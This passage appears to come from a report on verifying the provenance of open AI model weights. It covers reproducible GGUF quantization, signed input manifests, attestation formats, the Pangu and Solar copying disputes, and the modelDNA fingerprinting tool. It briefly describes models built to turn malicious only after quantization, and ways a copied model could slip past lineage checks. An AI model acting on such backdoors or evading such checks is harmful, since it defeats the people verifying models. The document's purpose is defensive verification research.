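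A checker also needs the exact importance matrix the quantizer used. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same model and the same sample text. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was about 0.006 per cent. When they quantized the model with their version, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different. If the publisher deletes the matrix, there may be no way to rebuild the file, even if the sample text is still public.

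### How a compiler setting changes the stored weights

Quantizing programs often multiply two numbers and add a third. Some processors can do this in one "fused" step that rounds once, at the end. Others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. A computer that kept only three digits would show the difference when calculating 1.12 × 1.12 + 0.004:

- In two steps, 1.2544 rounds to 1.25. Adding 0.004 gives 1.254, which rounds to 1.25.
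- In one fused step, the full result is 1.2584, which rounds to 1.26.

Real computers keep many more digits, so the discrepancy is tiny. But when two scales are nearly tied, as in the block above, it can change which one the program chooses. A developer traced the problem to this cause and proposed a fix to llama.cpp in July 2026, and Liu and Tsai independently confirmed the explanation.

In one test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was quantized into four formats. Repeating a conversion on the same machine always gave the same file. An arm64 machine and an x86 machine produced different files for three of the four formats, matching only for an 8-bit format that doesn't search for scales. In the 4-bit file, 0.22 per cent of the weights differed, mostly by very small amounts.

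The compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` turns off the fused step, and with that step off, all four formats matched across the two machines. Liu and Tsai checked whether this made the 4-bit model worse by measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. They tested only one model, one format and one collection of text, so the result doesn't rule out a larger loss of quality elsewhere. The fix was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

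The option makes the record much shorter, but a checker still needs to know the llama.cpp release and confirm that the option was on. The processor type can also matter, as it did with the blocks of zeros.

### Signing the inputs

If the quantizer signs only the GGUF file, the signature identifies who made the file but doesn't connect it to anything the original developer signed. Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of the inputs: a hash of the full-precision weights, the recipe, the exact importance matrix, the other components and the build environment. Other people can then test the claim that the file is a faithful copy.

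Most users wouldn't repeat the conversion themselves. Independent rebuilders would do it and post signed results to a public log, where users would look up the file. One honest rebuilder could expose a false claim, if the listed inputs can produce only one file. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs for some models and publishes the results of rebuilding them on different machines.

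If the same inputs can produce several files, a mismatch might not mean tampering. A checker could accept any file on a list of known legitimate results, but someone would have to compile that list. Liu and Tsai rebuilt a file from another bartowski repository in four environments and got three different results, none of which matched the published file. When exact comparison isn't possible, a checker can only test whether the differences look like ordinary rounding, and such statistical tests miss some targeted edits.

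Checking only part of the file is not much of a shortcut either. If a file has N groups of weights, someone has altered m of them, and a checker rebuilds k groups chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered group is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million groups of 256. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered groups, the checker has to rebuild about 810,000. The checker also has to download the full-precision weights, about 14 GB, to be sure of starting from the right numbers, so it makes more sense to rebuild everything.

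Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's conversions on ordinary processors. Other quantization methods run on graphics chips and may never give identical results on different machines. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest using special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which requires users to trust the hardware's maker.

### What an exact rebuild can't show

Re-derivation tests only the conversion. If the original weights are malicious, an honest conversion carries the problem into the quantized file, and the hashes still match. Researchers have also built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. A manifest specifies which importance matrix the quantizer used but doesn't show that it was a sensible choice. For one repository, Liu and Tsai also repeated the earlier conversion, from the developer's release to the 16-bit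 GGUF file, and got an exact match. Where that works, a checker can trace the quantized file back to the developer's weights, but still has to trust the developer.

A faithful copy may not work. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports that seven of the 305 eligible models in the official library of Ollama, the program that downloads models in the background, did not work. Exact rebuilds matched five of the seven, so nobody had corrupted those five files. Four quantized versions of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed, and adding a calibration step raised three of them from zero to between 46 and 69 per cent on HumanEval+, a programming test. A 15-task screen, which takes about 30 seconds per model, would have been a useful addition to the checks, because none of the 66 sampled models that passed it turned out to be broken.

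Quantization makes it difficult for a regulator to approve a model once and extend the approval to every faithful copy. It can change how well a model works, and an evaluation of the original is weak evidence about a version that can no longer do the same tasks. The regulator might have to limit the approval to certain formats or require a short test of each copy.

### Existing formats for recording a conversion

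Two existing proposals could carry some of the information in Liu and Tsai's manifest. One is *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a document anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. It describes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's answers, each containing a hash of the one before it. When someone quantizes a model, a new statement links the hash of the smaller file to the hash of the full-precision weights.

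The other is a bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a product. CycloneDX is a standard for these lists, and its *AI models and model cards* shows how to use it for a model, with entries for the model's "ancestors", training data, performance and limitations. A separate part called "formulation" describes how someone made the product. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to MBOM* (2025) lists quantization among its uses. Its worked example, for a very small program, records the command, the compiler version, the operating system and the laptop.

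| Information | Sharif's draft | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Hash and signature of the weights | Name and version, with an optional hash |
| Quantized file | Hash of the file and of each layer | Optional hash |
| Recipe | Name of the method | Can list every step and command |
| Calibration data | No field | Can list it as an input |
| Quantizing program | Name, version and hash | Can give the name and version |
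| Compiler and machine | No field | Can describe both |

Sharif's draft is better at proving which original a file claims as its source than at helping a checker rebuild the file. The hash of the quantizing program identifies one exact copy of it, but a checker with a different type of computer can't use the hash to build an equivalent. Sharif instead asks the quantizer to report how far each layer's weights moved, and recommends rejecting files with unusually large errors. This statistical check has the weakness that Liu and Tsai found in such checks. The draft also lists models that turn malicious after quantization among its motivating threats, but a valid chain of signatures could still end in such a model.

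CycloneDX can record nearly everything a rebuilder needs, but it requires very little of it. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes the list of components, the formulation and the signature optional. A bill of materials can therefore follow the standard and still be useless for re-derivation. Developers of ordinary software have already had this problem. In GitHub's *Extend SBOM "formulation" to allow correct recipe for re-making*, a contributor to a software project asks for the exact build commands and instructions for setting up a compatible environment, because the existing file lists only the tools and packages used in the original build.

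Neither format has much authority yet. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, and the version of 31 March 2026 expired on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite an August revision and say that it, too, doesn't require the calibration data or a usable description of the environment. They recommend that both formats require these details. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), another individual draft, covers a later stage, in which the company running a model signs each answer with the model's name. That signature wouldn't show how the weights were made.

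### What a host can do with a quantized file

Since every legitimate quantization has its own hash, a list of approved hashes would need very many entries. bartowski published 23 quantized versions of a single Qwen3.5 model, and other people can produce different files in the same 23 formats. Qwen's documentation gives users the commands to quantize its models themselves, starting from any of three full-precision versions. Kurt (2026) compared the 3- to 8-bit formats on a single Llama model because earlier evaluations were too inconsistent to help people choose between them. A regulator could add the popular versions to the list, but it would always be missing newer ones.

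Listing model names instead of hashes wouldn't identify a particular quantized copy. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running GGUF models on ordinary processors, calls "same model" insufficient once several quantized versions exist, and asks researchers to record the exact file name, size and hash.

An inference host chooses which file to run, so it can download the signed original, check the signature and quantize the model itself. A model hub can't do this for files that its users upload, so it needs other evidence.

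Re-deriving the quantized file from the original gives the strongest evidence that an upload is a faithful copy. The hub would need the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the right settings, and would have to repeat the conversion for each file. For files made with recent llama.cpp releases, it could often read the recipe from the header and try a few common environments. A failed match wouldn't justify removing the file, since the uploader may have used a different compiler.

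A signed chain of conversions takes much less work to check. The hub follows the hashes from the quantized file back to the original, verifies the signatures along the way, and then has to decide which quantizers to trust. The 198 popular repositories came from only 61 publishers, so a fairly short list of trusted quantizers could cover a large share of downloads, and public rebuild results could help keep those quantizers honest. Small publishers would have more trouble getting their files accepted.

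Both methods depend on the uploader wanting the file to pass, as under an allowlist. Someone who uploads a quantized copy of a banned model won't supply a manifest or name the parent. The hub could try re-deriving the file from every banned model, but it could miss a copy made with unusual settings. A denylist therefore still requires a lineage test, which can tolerate rounding. However, a lineage test is unsuitable for certifying that a copy is faithful, because a file with a few harmful changes would still closely resemble its parent.

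## Huawei's Pangu, Upstage's Solar and the evidence for copied weights

If an uploader hides a model's parent, other people have to infer it from the weights. Two companies have faced public accusations based on such inferences, and both denied them. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In January 2026 the chief executive of Sionic AI, a South Korean company, claimed that Upstage, also South Korean, had made Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.AI). The chief executive apologised within days, but the Pangu dispute was not resolved.

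### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as an open model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It has 72 billion weights, about five times as many as Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that it has layers with several alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every piece of text. Developers can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its blocks to make the experts and then training the result further, which they call upcycling.

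Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleged in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built Pangu by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B. They also accused Huawei of fabrication, because Huawei wrote in its technical report that it had trained the model itself, on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). HonestAGI posted the paper on GitHub on 4 July. It lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

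Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had made important innovations in the model's architecture, and that it was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

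The lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, which the accusers cited as evidence, according to zhangxinyue. The notice suggests that some of the code came from Qwen, but it is much weaker evidence that the weights did, since a developer can borrow the code that runs a model and still train the model from scratch.

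HonestAGI's page then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available. The GitHub user sweetsky123 posted a copy of *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* with a note that the original had "inexplicably disappeared".

### How the layer-deviation test works

Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. These are tables of weights that help determine how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. Yoon and colleagues reduce each table to a single number, its standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. For example, a table containing 0.01, −0.01, 0.07 and −0.07 has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

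Repeating this for the query matrix in every layer gives a curve, σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L, where L is the number of layers. The next step is to normalise the curve by subtracting its average μ and dividing by its own standard deviation s:

zₗ = (σₗ − μ) / s

The last step is to correlate the normalised curves of the two models, A and B. The correlation is the average of the products, layer by layer:

ρ = (1/L) Σ zₗᴬ zₗᴮ

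A result of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In the following example, models A, B and C have five layers each. B is a further-trained copy of A, and C is unrelated to either.

| Layer | Deviation in A | Deviation in B | Deviation in C | A normalised | B normalised | C normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
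| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The products for A and B are 0.25, 2.25, 0, 2.25 and 0, which average 0.95. B's weights are spread twice as widely as A's overall, but normalising removes that difference. The products for A and C average 0.6. C's deviations rise from the first layer to the last, and A's also tend to be larger in the later layers, which is enough to produce a fairly high score.

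Yoon and colleagues do this for all four kinds of attention matrix. If one model has more layers than the other, they stretch the shorter curve to match, filling the gaps with straight lines between its points. They chose the attention matrices because upcycling can directly change the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that become the experts), and because smaller components such as biases are easy to alter. Rescaling all the weights or changing their order within a matrix doesn't affect the score.

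The test can therefore compare models with different designs, but it discards nearly all the information in the weights. It reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to its standard deviation, plotted as a single point on a curve, and two matrices with no numbers in common can have the same standard deviation. A high score shows only that the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer in a similar way.

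### How unusual is 0.927?

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 on the query matrices, 0.928 on the key matrices, 0.939 on the value matrices and 0.973 on the output matrices, an average of 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models with one another, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Without that baseline the average is hard to interpret, because someone used to correlations in other fields might take even 0.6 as a sign of a real connection. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of other pairs.

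Pangu's score looks unusual against the background. Yoon and colleagues also tested models whose parents were known. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a fine-tune of a Llama model, had almost the same curves as its parent, as did two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. The closest parallel to the alleged copying was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion weights. Its curves still strongly resembled its parent's.

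These checks suggest that the test can detect real derivatives. It is harder to show that false matches are rare, and the evidence for that is thin. Twelve models make only 66 pairs. Suppose that one unrelated pair in 25 would score as high as Pangu and Qwen. There would still be about a 7 per cent chance that none of the other 65 pairs did, even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, because each model appears in eleven of them. At that rate, a host that compared an innocent upload with 20 restricted models would have a better than even chance of a false match.

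Separately trained models also score surprisingly high against each other, at 0.3 to 0.7. If their curves varied at random, two 50-layer models would typically score within about 0.14 of zero. The models therefore tend to share a pattern across their layers, perhaps because developers use similar architectures, starting values and training methods. A company that followed another's methods very closely might then get an unusually high score without copying any weights. Within the Qwen family, scores ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the variation expected among models with shared training methods. The top of that range is close to Pangu's score.

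They don't report the control that would address this problem, which is to train two models by the same method from different random starting weights and see how they score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* estimates the background similarity more rigorously, by simulating many alternative versions of each model's weights, applying the same comparison to them and counting how often they look as similar as the real pair. This gives a p-value, the probability of such a strong resemblance if the models were independent. On 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. However, the method's assumptions don't hold if someone has changed the architecture, as HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had.

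Besides the average score, HonestAGI pointed to the feed-forward blocks, whose curves were very similar in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B but differed substantially between two Qwen models. An update preserved in sweetsky123's copy extends the comparison to the attention biases, extra numbers that the early Qwen models used and most other open models had abandoned. The biases also matched closely, as did the normalisation layers. The update argues that the matches are too many to be a coincidence.

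This argument is weaker because the matches are not independent of one another. They all come from the same kind of layer-by-layer comparison, so a shared training method could raise several scores at once. Yoon and colleagues also consider the high score for the output matrices especially strong evidence, because further training usually changes those matrices more than the others. One could draw the opposite conclusion, since after trillions of tokens of further training the output matrices should be the least similar of the four.

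The update also mentions messages from people who said they worked on Huawei's team and confirmed the accusation. HonestAGI admitted it couldn't verify who they were. The evidence justified an investigation of Pangu's origins but did not prove that Huawei had copied Qwen, let alone deliberately falsified its report. Both sets of weights were public and the calculation needs only a few lines of code, yet Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers during the dispute. A rerun could have confirmed the score but would not have explained what caused it.

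### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government programme to develop the country's own foundation models, alongside Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The first evaluation was due to start on 5 January 2026 and eliminate one team. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that on 1 January, Sionic AI's chief executive, Ko Suk-hyun, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between parts of the two models' normalisation layers.

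The programme required teams to train their models from scratch. KoreaTechDesk, a news site covering Korean start-ups, reports that the science ministry judged this by technical evidence, including whether a model had started from random weights and whether the developer could trace its whole training. Reusing any pre-trained weights disqualified a model, so Upstage could have lost its place if Ko had been right.

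A normalisation layer keeps the numbers passing through a model within a manageable range. It has one weight for each channel, and Solar and GLM-4.5-Air both have 4,096 channels. These weights normally start at 1 and remain mostly positive after training. Ko compared them using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

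If the numbers in two lists are all positive and roughly equal, the lists have a high cosine similarity even if their variations are unrelated. Suppose one model's weights are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and another's are 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their cosine similarity is 4.00 divided by 4.02, or about 0.995. Pearson correlation first subtracts each list's average, which leaves −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0 for the first model, and 0, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for the second. The correlation between these differences is exactly zero.

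Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, gave much the same explanation. At a briefing in Seoul on 2 January, he called the similarity a statistical illusion and compared Ko's method to accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both use the same alphabet.

Sionic AI reached the same conclusion when it redid its own analysis. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds the comparisons missing from the original accusation. One is with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and another with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. The table gives the results for the layer where each pair had the highest cosine similarity.

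| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Known fine-tune | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

With 4,096 values, chance typically produces a correlation within about 0.016 of zero, so Solar's result is what one would expect from an unrelated model. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM-4.5-Air, to check whether the layers corresponded in a different order. Layers at the same depth had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, hardly more than the 0.940 for layers at different depths. For INTELLECT-3, the company ruled out that the normalisation weights matched only because the model's developer had frozen them during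 fine-tuning, since more than 90 per cent of the values in the first three layers had changed.

HonestAGI's test avoids this mistake by subtracting each curve's average before comparing the curves. But this can't remove a trend that unrelated models share, such as a spread that grows in later layers, which is why the test's background is so far above zero.

Sionic AI's second analysis removes the evidence against Solar without proving that the model is independent. It covers about 190,000 of the model's 100 billion weights, and Sionic AI says that normalisation layers alone can't show where a model came from. Someone who copied a model could reset those layers, and researchers have since built tests meant to withstand more thorough alterations. Kim claimed more than the comparison supports. According to the Korean technology site Digital Today, he argued that the disputed layers made up only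 0.0004 per cent of Solar, so the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models, but the comparison didn't cover those other weights.

Kim also compared the two models' vocabularies. Solar's tokenizer has 196,000 entries and GLM's has about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41 per cent of Solar's. He said that tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70 per cent. This is good evidence that Upstage made its own tokenizer, but a developer can give a copied model a new one. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had done this, since Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's. Kim also said that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, as the codebase's licence allowed, and had since corrected the wording of its own licence notice.

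Ko apologised for publishing his suspicions before checking them properly. Asia Business Daily dates the apology to 3 January, while Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* dates it to 2 January and quotes him accepting that the similarity of those layers couldn't show that the models shared weights. The science minister praised the public debate on 3 January. According to KoreaTechDesk, the programme still planned another round of verification for Solar before its evaluation. Upstage was still in the programme in August 2026, when Financial News' *Upstage unveils 'Solar Pro 4,' becomes first Korean model* (2026) reported that it had released a newer model.

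### Training logs and checkpoints

Upstage's most direct evidence was its record of Solar's training. Kim showed the logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online. He said training had taken three months, and the records showed the model's errors falling and its test scores rising over that time.

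The start of such a record can help show whether a model's weights were copied. A model's loss, a measure of its errors, is high when it gives the correct next token a low probability. A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so one with Solar's 196,000 tokens should begin with a loss of about ln(196,000), or 12.2. A copied model that kept its old vocabulary would begin far lower, because it could already predict text. KoreaTechDesk reports that Solar's loss started high and fell gradually.

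A high starting loss doesn't prove that a model was trained from scratch, though. A copied model with a new tokenizer could also start with a high loss, because it would have to learn what the new tokens mean, but its loss would probably fall faster than a new model's. The company also writes the log itself, so a dishonest company could falsify it.

Checkpoints are harder to fake. An examiner could check whether the earliest one resembles GLM-4.5-Air. The examiner could also start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. This would require access to the training data and enough computing power. An exact match would be unlikely on different hardware, for the same reasons that quantized files are hard to reproduce.

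The examiner would also have to confirm that the released model was trained from the random weights in the first checkpoint. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) offers a possible method. An untrained model responds to random inputs more strongly in some positions of its final layer than in others, and a faint trace of this pattern survives training. The researchers trained four small models from different starting weights, using the same data in the same order. The p-values were all below 0.003 when they compared each trained model with its own starting weights, and all above 0.03 when they compared it with another model's. These models had only 12 layers, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a model of Solar's size.

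People at a briefing can look at training records but can't run tests like these. The accusation failed mainly because anyone could download the weights and see that an unrelated Microsoft model scored just as highly. Upstage still deserves credit for opening its records within a day, and the accusation would have been much harder to dismiss if the company had refused. The records answered the broader question of whether Solar had come from some other model, but the public largely had to trust Upstage on that until someone independent examined them.

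Unlike Upstage, Huawei faced an anonymous accuser, HonestAGI, and wasn't competing in a programme that required it to prove how it had trained its model. The burden of proof lay with HonestAGI, and Huawei may have had good commercial reasons to keep its training records private. An independent examiner could have tested Huawei's account in a confidential review. Venture Square reports similar concerns in South Korea, where experts said the Solar dispute had exposed the lack of a verification procedure that both the public and the industry would accept.

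A regulator could make such reviews more reliable by asking developers to hash their checkpoints during training and put the hashes in a public log, like the one Sigstore keeps for signatures. The hashes would reveal nothing about the weights. If someone later questioned the model's origin, the developer would give the checkpoints to an examiner, who could confirm that they matched the hashes and had existed on the dates in the log. The developer could still have copied a model before the first entry, so the examiner would have to check the earliest weights too. A host couldn't do this for every upload, but it could accept an examiner's signed finding about a particular set of files, as it could a regulator's signed approval.

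## Scanning Hugging Face for undeclared derivatives

The Pangu and Solar disputes each began when someone picked two models and compared them. A hub enforcing a ban on a model would have to search millions of repositories for derivatives itself, and uploaders often don't say where their weights came from.

### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to name a model's parent, so its records of which models derive from which have large gaps. Bin Adil and Aamir counted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. They also report that more than 60 per cent have no documented parent, but that figure comes from *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, March 2025). At that time, the hub had about 1.5 million models and labels for only about 400,000 links between parent and child models.

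*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, explains how the group reached a similar figure for about 800,000 models. About 290,000 had no model card. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to read the cards of the other 510,000, and about 35 per cent of those cards had no useful information about a parent. Nearly 60 per cent of all the models therefore had either no card or a card without this information. Many of the remaining 330,000 cards named only the foundation model at the root of the family. After reading 500 cards themselves, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the immediate parent, which would be about a fifth of all the models.

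The share of undeclared derivatives must be below 60 per cent, because some models without a declared parent were trained from scratch. Undocumented models also tend to be little used. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that in October 2022 only 42.8 per cent of the hub's models had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. One exception is MobileNet, a family of small vision models with over 70 million monthly downloads and only five documented fine-tunes, according to Horwitz and colleagues.

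*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of the derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Automation can help record a model's parentage, since the popular programs for merging models usually write the parents' names into the card.

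Hugging Face can infer the type of relation, but only once the uploader has named the parent. The company has asked volunteers to fill in missing parent names, and its staff have added some by hand. In August 2024, for example, the employee davanstrien proposed the missing entry for someone else's model in *Add base_model metadata*, and the model's owner accepted it.

Even a truthful entry may name a parent model that is no longer on the hub. Of the 33,870 models Horwitz and colleagues identified as the roots of families, 1,612 no longer existed there. One deleted version of the image generator Stable Diffusion left 3,038 broken references. If an authority ordered a hub to delete a banned model, the hub would need to keep a copy or a fingerprint of it to recognise its descendants.

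### What Hugging Face checks at upload

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file for malware each time somebody changes a repository. Its documentation also lists a scan for secrets, such as passwords left in a file by mistake, and a scan of pickle files, an older format for weights that can run code when a program loads it. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, provide further scans. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's software looks for code inside weight files and checks whether it is malicious. VirusTotal (2025), which checks files for malware, has since connected its own analysis to the hub.

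These scans look for harmful code and leaked secrets. The documentation doesn't list any check for whether an upload's weights came from another model, so a renamed copy of a banned model would pass if its files contained neither.

The malware scans show that it is possible to examine uploads on this scale. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company has scanned four million models since its partnership with Hugging Face began in October 2024. A lineage scan would need a comparison that takes little more compute than a malware scan and is very rarely wrong.

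### Comparing samples instead of whole files

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a free program released in July 2026, to reduce the amount of data the comparison requires. The user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face. The program reads the headers of the model's weight files, which list the position of every tensor, and downloads only the parts it needs.

The program reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each table of weights, or about 524,000 numbers in all. That is about 3 per cent of a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A fixed formula chooses the blocks using only the table's role in the model, its layer and its size, so the program reads the same positions in any two models whose tables have the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, the program downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.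 It saves the result as a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB.

The simplest way to compare two fingerprints is cosine similarity, the measure Ko used against Upstage. A score of 1 means the two lists of numbers are in the same proportions, and 0 means that, treated as vectors, they are perpendicular. Unlike the normalisation weights that misled Ko, the large tables that modelDNA samples contain positive and negative numbers spread around zero, so unrelated models score close to 0. The following example uses the three weights from the earlier illustration of quantization.

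| Model | Weights | Cosine similarity with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32, −0.18, 0.71 | 1 |
| Quantized copy | 0.30, −0.20, 0.70 | 0.999 |
| Unrelated model | 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.05 |

With half a million numbers instead of three, chance would typically produce a score within about 0.001 of zero.

Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on a 4-bit GGUF version of the model Mistral-7B. The program read 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file and converted the stored codes back into ordinary numbers. It also had to restore the original order of some rows, which conversion to GGUF changes in models of this type. The quantized copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model with tables of the same shape.

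The program also compares three other properties: the layer-by-layer spread that HonestAGI used against Huawei, the normalisation weights and biases, and the singular values, which measure how strongly a table stretches its input in different directions. A formula turns the four results into a probability that one model derives from the other.

The program compares each fingerprint with those of 37 base models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. If two related base models score almost equally, it reports a tie. When it can't make one of the four comparisons, it fills in the average result for unrelated models. This protects innocent developers but would also help somebody who posts a banned model in a format the program can only partly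 read.

An authority could circulate a denylist of fingerprints, which would let a hub search for a dangerous model without holding the model itself. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database is a 57 MB download and contains no complete set of weights.

### A test on fifteen models

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 models from six families, whose publishers had described each model's parentage in technical reports, release notes or model cards. They couldn't rely on the hub's own field for parentage, since the program is meant to check that field. They compared each model with eight possible parents.

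Thirteen of the 15 counted towards the score, and in all 13 the program ranked the true parent first, with a probability of at least 0.94. The test also included 107 "hard negatives", pairs of models from different families that the program should not link. It linked none of them, and its highest probability for any of them was 0.66. That score contradicts Bin Adil and Aamir's statement that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90, and it means the program would have labelled the evidence for an unrelated pair suggestive.

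The score excludes two derivatives because the program was expected to fail on them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, an older Upstage model that extends a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The program found no match because it has no step for working out which layers correspond. The other was a copy quantized with GPTQ, which packs the weights in a way the program can't unpack. The program ranked the copy's true parent first but gave no firm verdict. Excluding the two is reasonable for testing whether the comparison works on files the program can handle. But a hub relying on the program would have left both undeclared derivatives up, and neither technique is unusual.

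The program is less reliable at identifying how someone modified the parent model. It classed Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantized copy because fine-tuning had barely changed the weights (their cosine similarity to the parent's was 0.9998). It may also class a 4-bit copy of a base model as a fine-tune, since rounding changes the weights about as much as light training does. Enforcing a rule that permitted quantized copies but not fine-tunes would therefore require other evidence, such as re-derivation.

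This is a small test in an unreviewed paper by two independent authors who also wrote the program. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports compatible results from similar methods on more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. Three earlier weight tests, two of which supplied ideas for modelDNA, gave high scores to models with a common base. They were much worse at distinguishing pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from pairs by unrelated developers. This weakness hardly matters for a ban on one particular set of weights, because a developer normally trains each size separately, but it would matter for a ban on a developer's whole series.

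### From 107 pairs to 2.9 million models

No errors in 107 pairs sounds reassuring, but the hub is about 27,000 times larger than the test. Suppose that the program wrongly links 2.8 per cent of unrelated pairs. The chance of seeing no errors in 107 independent pairs would then be

(1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05

or about one in 20. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore can't rule out an error rate of nearly 2.8 per cent. At that rate, a hub that checked all 2.9 million repositories for derivatives of one banned model would wrongly flag about 80,000 of them. If a reviewer spent an hour on each, the work would take 40 people about a year. These numbers are arithmetic from Bin Adil and Aamir's results, not findings of theirs.

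The 80,000 is an upper limit on the false matches consistent with the test, and the real number could be far lower. Many repositories hold image or audio models that don't resemble a banned language model, and the program could rule them out from their headers alone. But the limit may be too low, because the same few models recur across the 107 pairs, as they do in HonestAGI's comparisons, so the pairs aren't independent. Searching for more than one banned model would also add false matches.

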